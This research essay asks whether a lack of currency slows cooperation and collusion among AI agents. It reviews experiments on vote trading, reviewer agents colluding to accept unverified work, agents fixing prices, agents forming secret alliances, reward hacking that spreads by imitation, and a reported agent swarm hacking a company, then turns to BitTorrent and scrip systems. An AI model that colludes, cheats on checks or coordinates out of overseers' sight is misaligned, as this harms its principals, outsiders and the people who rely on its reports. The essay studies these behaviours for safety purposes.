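### Favours without a currency

When energy became symbolic, agents could still see their balances and transfer units, but the units no longer kept anyone running. Agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the four comparison worlds with the same starting conditions. They didn't start using the units as money, just as Imas and Krishnan's agents didn't turn IOUs into money.

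Agents still traded in another form, exchanging votes for work. In the four symbolic worlds, they made 36 promises of access to puzzles. In five cases, a candidate asked an agent for its vote, received it, won, and then gave the agent the promised work. This is barter in favours with short-term credit, since the vote comes before the reward. The double coincidence of wants is already present, because every candidate wants votes and every voter wants work. An overseer who watched only the energy balances would have seen almost none of this trade.

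The fall in transfers and the rise in promises came mostly from different model families, so the results don't support the conclusion that agents replaced transfers with promises. Transfers fell by 39 across two GPT worlds, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. Promises there did not increase, so the GPT agents mostly stopped helping each other. The DeepSeek agents, which had hardly used transfers in the first place, made one fewer transfer and 27 more promises.

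Part of that increase may have occurred because agents in the symbolic worlds survived longer and so had more elections in which to make promises. They all lasted the full 25 days, whereas agents in the 12 main worlds lasted 11 days on average. Longer survival is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the agents made four times as many promises as those in the comparison worlds but lived only a little over twice as long.

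Promises were also an unreliable means of exchange, since only 9 of the 36 led to the promised work. Zhang and Shang counted just one of the others as a clear breach, because a candidate who loses, or whose conditions the voter didn't meet, hasn't broken a promise. In one world, an agent promised a voter one of the three task slots and first choice of category in return for its support. The agent won, gave the slots to three others, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Voters could remember a broken promise at the next election, but they couldn't recover the support they had given.

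These exchanges also depended on one agent having power over the work. When the winner had no such power, Zhang and Shang found no promises of access and no votes traded for it. The agents still had plenty to bargain over without a currency, but once no single agent controlled the scarce resource, nobody could offer access to it in return for votes.

### What the trials show about pooling

Zhang and Shang's elected allocator is the closest these experiments come to resource pooling, since it puts all the work under one agent's control. The agents gave it that control by voting, without buying anyone out, though the rules of the world had created the office. Compared with random assignment, an allocator left tasks unassigned on 2.7 fewer days per world, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. It also gave more of the work to itself, and inequality in energy rose.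 So the agents could pool control without money, but they had no good way to compensate those who lost out.

In the other trials, agents exchange things for separate use. None of them compares what happens with and without side payments when group members are asked to contribute unequal amounts to a joint project that is worth more than its parts. In theory, money has its clearest advantage in this case, but for now the claim about pooling rests on theory alone here.

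Agents can also fail to make good use of resources that are already pooled. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared resources such as a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. Agents that shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clear priorities. Agents placing food orders did better when they were kept from ordering before they had read their messages. None of these fixes involved a new way to pay, which suggests that poor coordination would still limit pooling among agents that had a token to pay with.

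The barter results come from small groups. Imas and Krishnan report the drop in success at 8 to 12 agents, Zhang and Shang used six, and Erdogan and colleagues used two. Testing what theory predicts for larger groups would require hundreds of agents and some control over how widely useful their goods are.

The short runs probably discouraged the use of credit in these trials. An agent with four messages to send, or about 11 days to live, has little reason to build a reputation or hold an IOU. AI agents that keep their memory and identity for months might rely on credit far more than these did.

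Generalising from even the strongest results is risky because models differ. Under the same rules and with the same information, GPT-6 Sol captured 97.7% of the gains from swapping and GPT-6 Luna 68.9%, a gap as large as many of the effects that might be attributed to money. Most of these trials also paired copies of one model, and mixed pairs can behave differently. When Erdogan and colleagues paired GPT-5.1 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, exact information lowered their joint gains by 9.6 percentage points in markets where one side had more scope to push for a larger share. The same information raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 by 10.8 to 23.8 points, depending on the market.

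## Experiments on how collusion starts and spreads among AI agents

Zhang and Shang's candidates offered work in return for votes, but collusion can also start without a deal. If C passes B's faulty work, there are at least four possible reasons:

- Payment or favour: B gives C compute, or promises to do something for C later.
- Shared incentive: C's own reward goes up when it passes B's work.
- Imitation: C has seen other reviewers pass faulty work.
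- Memory of past dealings: C has passed B's work before and carries on, even though its original reason has gone.

Barter can block a payment or a favour when two agents don't each have something the other wants. But an agent doesn't need to trade to follow its own incentive, copy another reviewer or repeat itself. So how well barter protects against collusion depends on how much collusion involves an exchange, and most experiments so far have studied collusion that doesn't.

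### Two agents that check each other's work

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduced a simple setting for studying collusion. In the version that a later study used, two agents, Alice and Bob, each test a short program and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log of every step it took. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject.

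Cahyono (2026) reports in *Sticky Collusion* that Shi and colleagues found collusion (both agents accepting anyway) in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to relax the rule. In others, one agent privately decided that a summary was good enough.

This follows from the reward, which gives an agent 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right and another 10 if the partner's verdict on the agent's work is right. If both agents have done their work correctly, Alice earns the following.

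| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice accepts | 20 | 10 |
| Alice rejects | 10 | 0 |

Alice gains 10 points by accepting, whatever Bob does. More generally, accepting raises Alice's expected score whenever Bob's work is more likely to be right than wrong. Alice would accept even if it expected nothing from Bob in return. The agents share an incentive and are not trading favours, because doing a favour means giving something up.

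The agents were also breaking a rule that nobody could follow without rejecting good work. Cahyono thinks this was a reasonable adaptation at first, but that it lasted too long. Although the colluding agents had stopped following the procedure, they rarely accepted bad work when they could see that it was bad. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faults in Bob's work, the agents read the logs, and they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

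### What keeps collusion going

Cahyono tested whether collusion continues after its cause is gone. Pairs played until both agents had accepted for the second time, and the study then saved their history. It resumed each of these 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, many times with a single change, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted after the change.

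| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

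Pairs of agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. This result depends on the task, though. In a small trial where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of testing programs, collusion continued in only 1 of 25 episodes after the agents were told that the reward had stopped.

When a fresh agent replaced one member of a colluding pair after the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work. The remaining colluder still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. An agent trading acceptances would have had good reason to stop once it got none in return. Some trading may have occurred, because GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders accepted less often with a newcomer than with their old partner. But the newcomer also kept citing the rule, which could also explain the drop.

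While the reward continued, newcomers soon learned to accept as well. Cahyono paired colluders with newcomers from a different model in 90 runs, and collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of them. It formed in 38 of 90 pairs with the same mix of models but no experienced colluder. An experienced colluder clearly made collusion more likely, but the incentive was often enough without one.

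Collusion also depended on what the agents remembered. Wiping both memories ended it in every history. Deleting only the past chat reduced collusion to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini, but left it at 100% for DeepSeek. In a trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once. Those that could remember the last five stopped gradually, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

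In Kocherlakota's theory, memory can replace money because agents use it to help those who have helped others. Cahyono's colluding agents, however, kept accepting work from newcomers that had never accepted theirs, so they seem to have used memory as a precedent rather than as a record of who owed what. This kind of collusion doesn't require a token or a reliable ledger.

### Asking for a favour

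Cahyono also tested a direct request for a favour, using only GPT-6-Luna. Bob's recorded answer was wrong. Bob admitted to Alice that some tests had failed but still asked for help, saying "I accepted your last one; please accept mine."

Alice accepted the wrong work in 2 of 27 episodes when the pair had been colluding, in none of 29 episodes with pairs that had not yet colluded, and in none of 27 with fresh agents. If the two acceptances had fallen at random among the 83 episodes, both would have been in the colluding group about 10% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

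Under the game's reward rule, both agents lose 10 points when wrong work is accepted, so Bob would not have earned any points from the favour it asked for. The low numbers therefore don't show that agents refuse to trade favours. A fair test would let Bob gain more from the acceptance than Alice loses.

A second probe came closer, because each agent could do exactly the favour the other wanted. An auditor asked both agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if the agent said no, so each could have lied for the other. Yet all 60 answers from colluding agents were truthful. The agents had accepted work without the log, and they told the auditor they had never received it.

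In another probe, agents could bid up to 30 points for their partner's complete log. Fresh agents bid 10.8 points on average, and colluding agents bid 7.2. Agents with a rewarded history but no collusion bid 6.8, so Cahyono attributes the lower bids to rewarded play. Although the agents could not pay one another, this shows that a means of payment can help agents follow rules as well as break them, since it can let them buy what they need to comply.

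### Price fixing and other swaps of like for like

In some kinds of collusion, agents give something up for one another but already have a double coincidence of wants. Price fixing is the clearest example. Each seller would like to undercut the others but wants them not to undercut it. Since every seller both gives and receives restraint, they can exchange it without a token.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche, much as the Texas dairies divided up school districts.

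When the agents had no direct channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic treats this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers of the same product also end up charging the same price. The important measure is how far the price is above the competitive level.

Cahyono found a related problem in a trial with two sellers. New agents initially charged more than a monopolist would, before they'd had any chance to collude. In three of five markets, prices later settled in a range that Cahyono counted as collusive. Cahyono then continued each of these three markets for 10 more periods, both with the original sellers and with a new agent replacing one of them. The original sellers both stayed in the range for all 30 periods, but after a replacement, both sellers were in it for only 9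 of 30. The new agent ended the pattern by raising prices, not by restoring competition.

Agents built on the same model may also match prices simply because they make decisions in similar ways. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their shared code the same name. This supports the earlier suggestion that copies could settle on a scheme without discussing it. Similarity can also undo cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, they all chose betrayal at the same time, which lowered their own rewards.

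Adding sellers seems to make price fixing harder. Cahyono cites a study by Keppo and colleagues in which collusion fell as the number of sellers rose, although not steadily. With more sellers, there are more agents that might undercut the rest. This obstacle is different from a shortage of matching wants, and introducing a token would not remove it.

### Private channels and secret alliances

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied whether agents choose to collude when they are free to refuse. They offered one player in a four-player game a secret advantage, either a private channel or a set of hints. If the player accepted, it picked a partner, and the advantage took effect only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer described the advantage as secret and unfair to the other players.

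Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of these offers. Many of the alliances still failed to form, as the table shows for the private channel.

| Model offered the channel | Accepted the offer | Formed an alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner, and it always refused. Claude usually gave fairness as its reason, so it is not clear that a payment would have changed its answer, as it could when a barter fails because one side doesn't want what the other has. When the offer used neutral wording, with no mention of unfairness and no adversarial language, Claude accepted the channel every time. Qwen2.5-72B, the other model that had refused, accepted 58% of the time.

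Zeng and Rudzicz also let four small, older models play with these advantages. In one game, Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. After two players got a private channel, the share of claims they challenged fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Nearly three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.

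These promises may have been an uneven exchange, even though they look like a swap of identical favours. If four players take turns in a fixed order, only one of two neighbours can challenge the other until somebody drops out. The player that gave protection would then have needed something else in return. That may have been information, because about 80% of the messages also shared information about the sender's cards. If so, these small models bartered protection for information without money.

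The alliances also hurt outsiders. In the other game, Cleanup, players collect apples, and more grow only if they keep a river clean. Once the alliance formed, its members kept earning, but players outside it gained little.

Private channels have similar effects outside games. Cahyono reports that in *Colosseum*, a study by Nakamura and colleagues, agents doing workplace tasks used a private channel to form coalitions that gained at their team's expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Agents that work for one developer towards one goal have no obvious reason to demand something in return for helping each other, so barter would probably not have limited their coordination.

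### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents that never offer them anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how this happens. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass the check that grades it.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They could report the faulty test or submit honest code that failed. The instructions forbade code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

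| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

An incentive led to the first cheats. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. Once a cheat was in the record, other agents had a method that worked and a sign that the system allowed cheating.

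The first cheater received nothing in return. A cheat, like B's dataset, can be copied without its holder losing it. B could withhold its dataset until another agent offered something in exchange, but the cheats were in a file that every teammate could open, and barter cannot slow the spread of something agents can get without trading.

Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. After three rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

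In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with a planted record, because agents near a cheater may have differed in other ways, such as how tempting their problem was. The spread also varied a lot between problems, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Cheating by Vaid's agents carried over to new tasks mainly through the agents' own memory. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

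An agent that copies another's cheating isn't always colluding as defined here, because it can do so without coordinating with anyone. Copying still matters for the claim that barter slows the spread of collusion, because if agents can learn to break a rule just by reading each other's work, the rule-breaking can spread through a whole network without any trade.

### Why one replication found no copying

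Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, ran a similar experiment in an ordinary coding project and got a very different result. Mawer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test that no honest solution could pass. In some runs, the project already contained a similar cheat, with a note saying that someone had approved it. The agent did not cheat in any of the 200 runs, but it also never removed the old cheat in the 80 runs where it was still in the code.

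Mawer's explanation is that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts, so an old cheat in the code is not enough to teach them. This may be partly right, but Vaid's results suggest it is incomplete. When Vaid removed the sentence about acceptance from a record that contained a cheat, 68 of 84 agents still copied the cheat. When Vaid removed the accepted and rejected labels instead, 74 of 84 copied it.

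The choice of model is probably more important. Mawer tested only two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Like them, the one Claude model in Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat. It also reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Claude models can still copy cheats from other agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained some agents in a way that led them to cheat, then showed those agents' work to other agents. After seeing examples from one of the cheating agents, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Agents were more likely to copy a cheat that looked like a normal part of a test setup.

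Hu and colleagues found that cheating could continue after the original cheat had left, because each agent learned from the one before. Agents that assigned tasks but did not cheat sometimes favoured the cheaters because their results looked better, so cheaters could get more work without bribing anyone.

In most of these studies, researchers planted the first cheat or trained an agent to produce it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent working on mathematical proofs that found a way to fool the checker on its own. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents came across the false ones while looking for useful techniques. The library was a form of resource pooling, and it spread the cheat as easily as honest work.

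### How far barter could slow each route

| Route | What has to change hands | Likely effect of having no token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment or favour | Something the other agent wants | Possibly large if the agents want different things, small if they want the same |
| Shared incentive | Nothing | Little or none |
| Imitation | Only information, usually free | Little or none |
| Memory of past dealings | Nothing | Little or none once collusion has formed |

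These are inferences, since none of the experiments compared agents that could pay each other with agents that could not. The experiments still suggest that withholding a means of payment would be a poor general defence against collusion. Cahyono's agents earned points they could not pass to one another, and this was enough to start collusion in all three models. Removing the agents' means of payment but leaving such a reward in place would have changed very little.

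However, researchers have mostly built settings where agents don't need to pay each other to collude. Anthropic gave every seller the same costs, so each could expect a similar share of the gains from high prices. Cahyono rewarded both agents equally. McAfee and McMillan's cartels lost money without side payments because their members valued the prize differently, and AI agents with different tools, costs or owners may face the same problem. The experiments show that collusion can spread without payment, but they cannot show how much more collusion there would be if agents could pay each other.

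Barter could also matter when agents move from one kind of collusion to another. Suppose several reviewers pass faulty work because they have seen others do it, but C refuses because its owner runs strict checks. Imitation alone won't persuade C, so B would have to offer something C wants enough to take the risk. Barter may therefore do most to protect the agents that are hardest to persuade. If one of those agents holds a veto, as Claude did over its alliances, protecting it could matter more than the number of agents involved.

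### An experiment with and without a token

A direct test would give agents the same opportunity to collude and change only whether they can pay each other. Suppose each agent needs one other agent to approve its work. An agent gains 10 points from a false approval, and the reviewer loses an average of 2 points in penalties for getting caught. Unlike in Cahyono's game, the reviewer would gain nothing from the approval itself, so every false approval would be a favour.

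The researchers could assign reviewers in two ways. In mutual pairs, A reviews B and B reviews A, so they can swap approvals and each gain 8 points. In a ring, A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, so no two agents can swap approvals. With a token, any worker in the ring could pay its reviewer the equivalent of 2 to 10 points.

Four versions would help to separate the possible causes:

- Agents have no points they can pass on and no shared record.
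- Agents have a token they can transfer.
- Agents receive the same number of units but cannot transfer them.
- Agents have no token, but a shared record lists who has approved whose work.

The third version would show whether the mere presence of something like money changes how agents behave. The fourth would test whether credit can substitute for a token. In every version, the researchers should vary whether agents can see other agents' false approvals, because otherwise they could mistake imitation for an effect of payment.

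If barter slows collusion, the token should increase false approvals in rings and make little difference in mutual pairs. When reviewers are assigned at random, the token's effect should also grow with the group, because the share of agents that can swap approvals shrinks, as in the calculation for random wants. If the effect doesn't grow, the agents are probably arranging longer rings, relying on credit or copying each other.

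The researchers would need to record the number of colluding groups and how large each became, since barter could make collusion rarer but involve more agents each time. They could then replace one member of a group, as Cahyono did, to see whether groups whose members pay each other stay together better than groups whose members trade favours.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. If the researchers record only whether each group ends up colluding, they would need about 100 groups in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% of groups to 25%. With 100 agents per group, comparing two versions would take 20,000 agents, about as many as Vaid used in all 17 experiments. Smaller groups would require far fewer agents and would be enough to show whether a token matters in rings at all.

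The result could depend on the choice of models. Barter would show no effect on a model that never gives false approvals or on one that gives them freely. The experiment would be most informative with models that sometimes refuse, tested both with copies of themselves and with agents from other developers.

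## Systems in use: file sharing, computing credits and today's AI agents

Ordinary software bartered on a large scale long before today's AI agents existed. On BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files online, users exchange uploads for downloads, without money. Its programs follow fixed rules instead of negotiating, so they are weak evidence of how AI agents would bargain. But like AI agents, they can barter only when each side has something the other wants, and researchers have estimated how much trade this requirement prevents among hundreds of thousands of users.

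### How BitTorrent barters

BitTorrent cuts each file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte. A server called a tracker gives each newcomer a random list of peers (other users downloading the same file), and the peers tell one another which pieces they have. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, sets out how a peer then decides whom to serve:

- Every ten seconds, it ranks its contacts by how fast each has been sending it data over roughly the last 20 seconds.
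- By default it serves four peers at a time, mostly those at the top of the ranking, and refuses the rest.
- It always serves one peer regardless of that peer's speed, and picks a new one every 30 seconds, so that it can discover better partners.
- If a peer sends it nothing for over a minute, it stops serving that peer except as one of these trials.

The trials also help newcomers, which have nothing to trade until someone gives them a first piece.

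BitTorrent's rules reward peers that send more than their rivals, but not in proportion to what they send. *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues) gives the example of a peer that can upload 20 units and serves two others at a time. X, Y and Z send it 5, 7 and 10 units, so it picks Y and Z and sends each of them 10. Y gets back more than it gave, and could cut its upload to just over 5 without losing its place. A modified program called BitTyrant does this, sending each partner only as much as it needs to keep its place. *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, an earlier paper by Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, concluded that the incentives were not robust. *BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues) argues that peers bid for places rather than trade tit for tat.

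Barter still works well within a single file, because everyone wants the same file and holds different parts of it. A 400-megabyte file has 1,600 pieces. If two peers have ten random pieces each, each will almost certainly have something the other lacks. Matching is hardest between a newcomer and a peer that has nearly finished. If the newcomer has ten pieces and the other peer has 1,500, there is a 52% chance that the newcomer has nothing the other peer needs. Once the newcomer has 100 pieces, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Peers also download the rarest pieces first, which keeps their holdings different.

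Cohen says the rules aim for Pareto efficiency, but defines it as a state in which no two peers could both gain from an exchange. Goldman and Starr would call that pairwise optimality, a weaker condition. The difference matters once users want different files.

### When users want different files

A peer that has finished its download needs nothing more from the others, and many leave straight away. Someone who has film X and wants film Y can upload X all day without getting anything in return from the people sharing Y.

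Piatek and colleagues measured the results in 2007 by joining tens of thousands of groups of users, each sharing one file. About a quarter of the time, a group delivered no data. A test program that uploaded 100 kilobytes per second typically downloaded at 14, and uploading 100 times as much only doubled the typical download speed. Too few users kept sharing after their downloads finished. If users had kept sharing for a week instead of a day, the typical file would have had three times as many copies available.

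Two users could in principle keep track of what they owed each other and settle up in another group, but they seldom met twice. Of the pairs that shared a group in August 2007, over 91.5% never shared another, even assuming that nobody ever left. If users stayed for eight hours, fewer than 1% of pairs met again. Most of these users were more like Fauvelle's strangers than Graeber's neighbours, so credit between pairs couldn't replace money. Another network, eDonkey, did keep a running account for each pair. Its downloads were also slow, and Piatek and colleagues suspect that its users too met only once.

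Piatek and colleagues proposed passing credit through a middleman. Suppose B has uploaded to a popular user, P, who has uploaded to A. A can then repay P by serving B, provided B has a receipt signed by P. The 2,000 most popular users were enough to connect 97% of users, either directly or through one middleman. In tests, the scheme performed better than ordinary BitTorrent.

Users could also run out of credit even though they were willing to trade. New credit arose only when someone uploaded to a middleman, and the 2,000 most popular users accounted for just 1.6% of all demand. Piatek and colleagues' solution was to count each byte sent to a middleman as 100 bytes. So a record of favours can need the same kind of management as a money supply.

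### How much trade do direct swaps prevent?

*Bilateral and Multilateral Exchanges for Peer-Assisted Content Distribution* (Aperjis, Johari and Freedman, 2011) compares two designs for file sharing. In bilateral exchange, users download only from people they upload to. In multilateral exchange, they earn a virtual currency by uploading and can spend it on downloads from anyone. At equilibrium, multilateral exchange is always Pareto efficient, while bilateral exchange is efficient only when the swaps match those users would have chosen with money at a single set of prices.

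The loss can occur even when everyone trades. Suppose three users each have one file and want both of the others, but A prefers B's, B prefers C's and C prefers A's. Because B wants A's file less than C's, A may have to send B two units of data for each unit it gets back. B has the same problem with C, and C with A. If each user instead sent data to the one who most wants its file, all three would get one unit of their favourite file for each unit they sent.

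Aperjis and colleagues used records of 1,364,734 BitTorrent downloads, by 679,523 users across 7,323 files, to estimate how many users could trade. They simulated users who each held one file and wanted one, both chosen at random according to the files' popularity in these records. Most users couldn't trade in pairs, but nearly all could if the system allowed rings of any length. With at least 600,000 users, a very large share could trade in rings of three users.

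A rough calculation shows why rings help so much. If all the files were equally popular, the chance that two users could swap would be 1 in 7,323², or about 1 in 54 million, so only about 1.3% of the 679,523 users would have anyone to swap with. For a ring of three, each user can choose the other two members in about 462 billion ways, and each choice has a 1 in 393 billion chance of working. About 69% of users would find at least one ring.

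Direct swaps are easier when a few files are much more popular than the rest, because many people hold and want the same ones. Aperjis and colleagues prove that almost everyone in a large enough system can swap directly if popularity falls steeply enough from one file to the next. The cut-off is a curve on which the tenth most popular file is a tenth as popular as the top file, the hundredth is a hundredth as popular, and so on. In BitTorrent, uneven popularity was not enough on its own.

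Offering more files makes a bigger difference. If everyone has ten files instead of one, each user is ten times as likely to have what the other wants, so a match is about 100 times as likely. In the simulations, over 96% of users could swap directly when each shared at least ten files. For 90% of users to find a partner, the system needed a million users if they had five files each, but only 50,000 if they had 20.

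Few real users had that much to offer. In the records, only 32% had more than one file and only 2% had more than ten. A few people with over 400 files raised the average to two, but fewer users could trade than if everyone had held exactly two.

These figures show only whether a user has a partner, not how much either side gains. The simulation also assigns files at random. Real tastes cluster, so people who like the same kind of film may find partners more easily than the simulated users did. Aperjis and colleagues also assume that nobody downloads an unwanted file to trade it, though doing so uses only some bandwidth.

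The results suggest that relying on direct swaps would seriously limit trade for AI agents that are narrow specialists, but much less for agents that can each offer many things. A general-purpose agent that can write code, check data and run searches can barter more easily than one that holds a single dataset. Dividing goods into smaller pieces could also help, as it does within a BitTorrent file, but only if the agents want different parts of the same thing. This could work for a large dataset, but not for an approval, which can't be divided.

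### Currencies for computing

Designers of shared computing systems have often issued their own currency, or scrip, to stop people from taking resources without contributing any. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2016) works out how much scrip a system should have.

In their model, at random times an agent wants a job done and must pay one coin for it. The system picks a worker at random from those who volunteer. The agent gains more from having the job done than the worker loses by doing it. Coins have no other use, so each agent volunteers only while it has fewer than a certain number, called its threshold.

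The table gives the share of requests that fail because the agent has no coin to pay with. It uses the model's formula for a large group of identical agents with a threshold of ten coins.

| Average coins per agent | Requests that fail for lack of a coin |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.7% |

More coins aren't always better, because the threshold, which the table holds fixed, would in reality fall as coins are added. An agent with plenty of coins can go a long time without working. If others are also rich, few of them will volunteer, so the agent can expect to find work easily when it needs some, and it stops working sooner. When every agent reasons this way, even fewer volunteer, which gives each of them another reason to stop. Past a critical number of coins per agent, the only equilibrium in strategies of this kind is for nobody to work for coins. Kash and colleagues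 call this a monetary crash, and adding more coins can't reverse it.

The system works best when the amount of money is just below the critical level, but there a small mistake about how agents behave could bring the whole system down. The researchers therefore advise designers to leave some margin.

Both extremes occurred in a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington. Its members paid each other in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. At first there were too few coupons, so couples saved them and stayed home, which left nobody to babysit for. The co-op issued more, and couples started going out again. But it kept issuing them until most couples felt they had plenty and nobody wanted to babysit.

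Some agents might collect coins for their own sake. These hoarders take money out of circulation, so ordinary agents run out more often, and the designer has to issue more to make up for it. But because hoarders always want another coin, somebody is always willing to work, and the system can't crash completely.

Agents that work for free have the opposite effect, much like adding money. A few of them make everyone else better off, but too many remove the reason to earn coins. In one example, each agent can do 1% of the jobs, and the worker's loss from doing a job is a tenth of the requester's gain. If more than 1,145 agents work for free, no ordinary agent has a reason to work, however large the system is. Jobs still get done, but only by the volunteers. AI agents trained to be helpful could undermine a token in this way, though the model was not designed to describe them.

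Agents can also profit from fake identities. If every newcomer receives some coins, an agent can earn money by joining again under another name. Starting newcomers with nothing prevents this, but an agent with several names still has a better chance of getting work. Kash and colleagues find that the first few extra names bring most of the benefit, so even a modest charge for each new name should discourage most of the extra names.

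The model also covers groups whose members pool their coins. Any member can make a request as long as someone in the group has a coin, so members go without less often. They also work less, which usually leaves outsiders better off because they can find work more easily. Kash and colleagues call this collusion, but the benefit to outsiders makes it closer to a harmless coalition. Tokens can help with resource pooling because agents that want completely different things can still share coins. However, Kash and colleagues point out that agents able to allocate everything well within their group wouldn't need scrip. They suggest that loans could give everybody much of the same benefit, if the system can prevent abuse.

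The crash depends on a fixed price per job. If agents could bargain, prices would probably rise as coins became more plentiful, which has the same effect as reducing the money supply. Kash and colleagues warn that letting prices vary brings speculation, booms and busts, and that setting prices takes effort. AI agents may be able to negotiate with little effort, but that would not protect them from booms and busts.

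A record of contributions can distort behaviour even when it isn't a currency. SETI@home, which borrowed volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of intelligent life, ranked its contributors by how much work they had done. Some were so keen to reach the top that they returned fake results.

### How AI agents pay in late 2026

AI agents can now often use ordinary money, so many of them don't need to barter or create a currency. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts their users connect, as *Fortune* reported in December 2026. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) compares agents that buy and negotiate for people to the representatives described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose agreements bind the person who authorised them. A seller can therefore seek payment from that person and doesn't have to trust the agent to repay a favour.

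Companies have also developed ways to prove that an agent has permission to pay. Google worked with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, on a payment protocol for agents. According to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), the protocol uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" to handle payments that agents start.

Some agents can pay other agents, not just human sellers. On 30 June 2026, after a trial with 50 firms, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where AI agents can find, hire and pay one another. They pay in digital tokens pegged to the dollar (Ramesh, 2026, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*). These tokens should be less prone to the crash that Kash and colleagues describe. Scrip is worthless unless other members will work for it, whereas an agent's owner can presumably exchange the tokens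 for dollars to spend elsewhere, as long as the peg holds.

Money doesn't solve the problem of finding the right partner. Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which agents for customers and businesses could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay through a central system. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search worked perfectly, and results got much worse as the market grew. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Finding suitable services is still a concern for people building such markets, and Ramesh reports that Albert Castellana, a co-founder of the decentralised network GenLayer, called it one of the largest obstacles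 to wider use.

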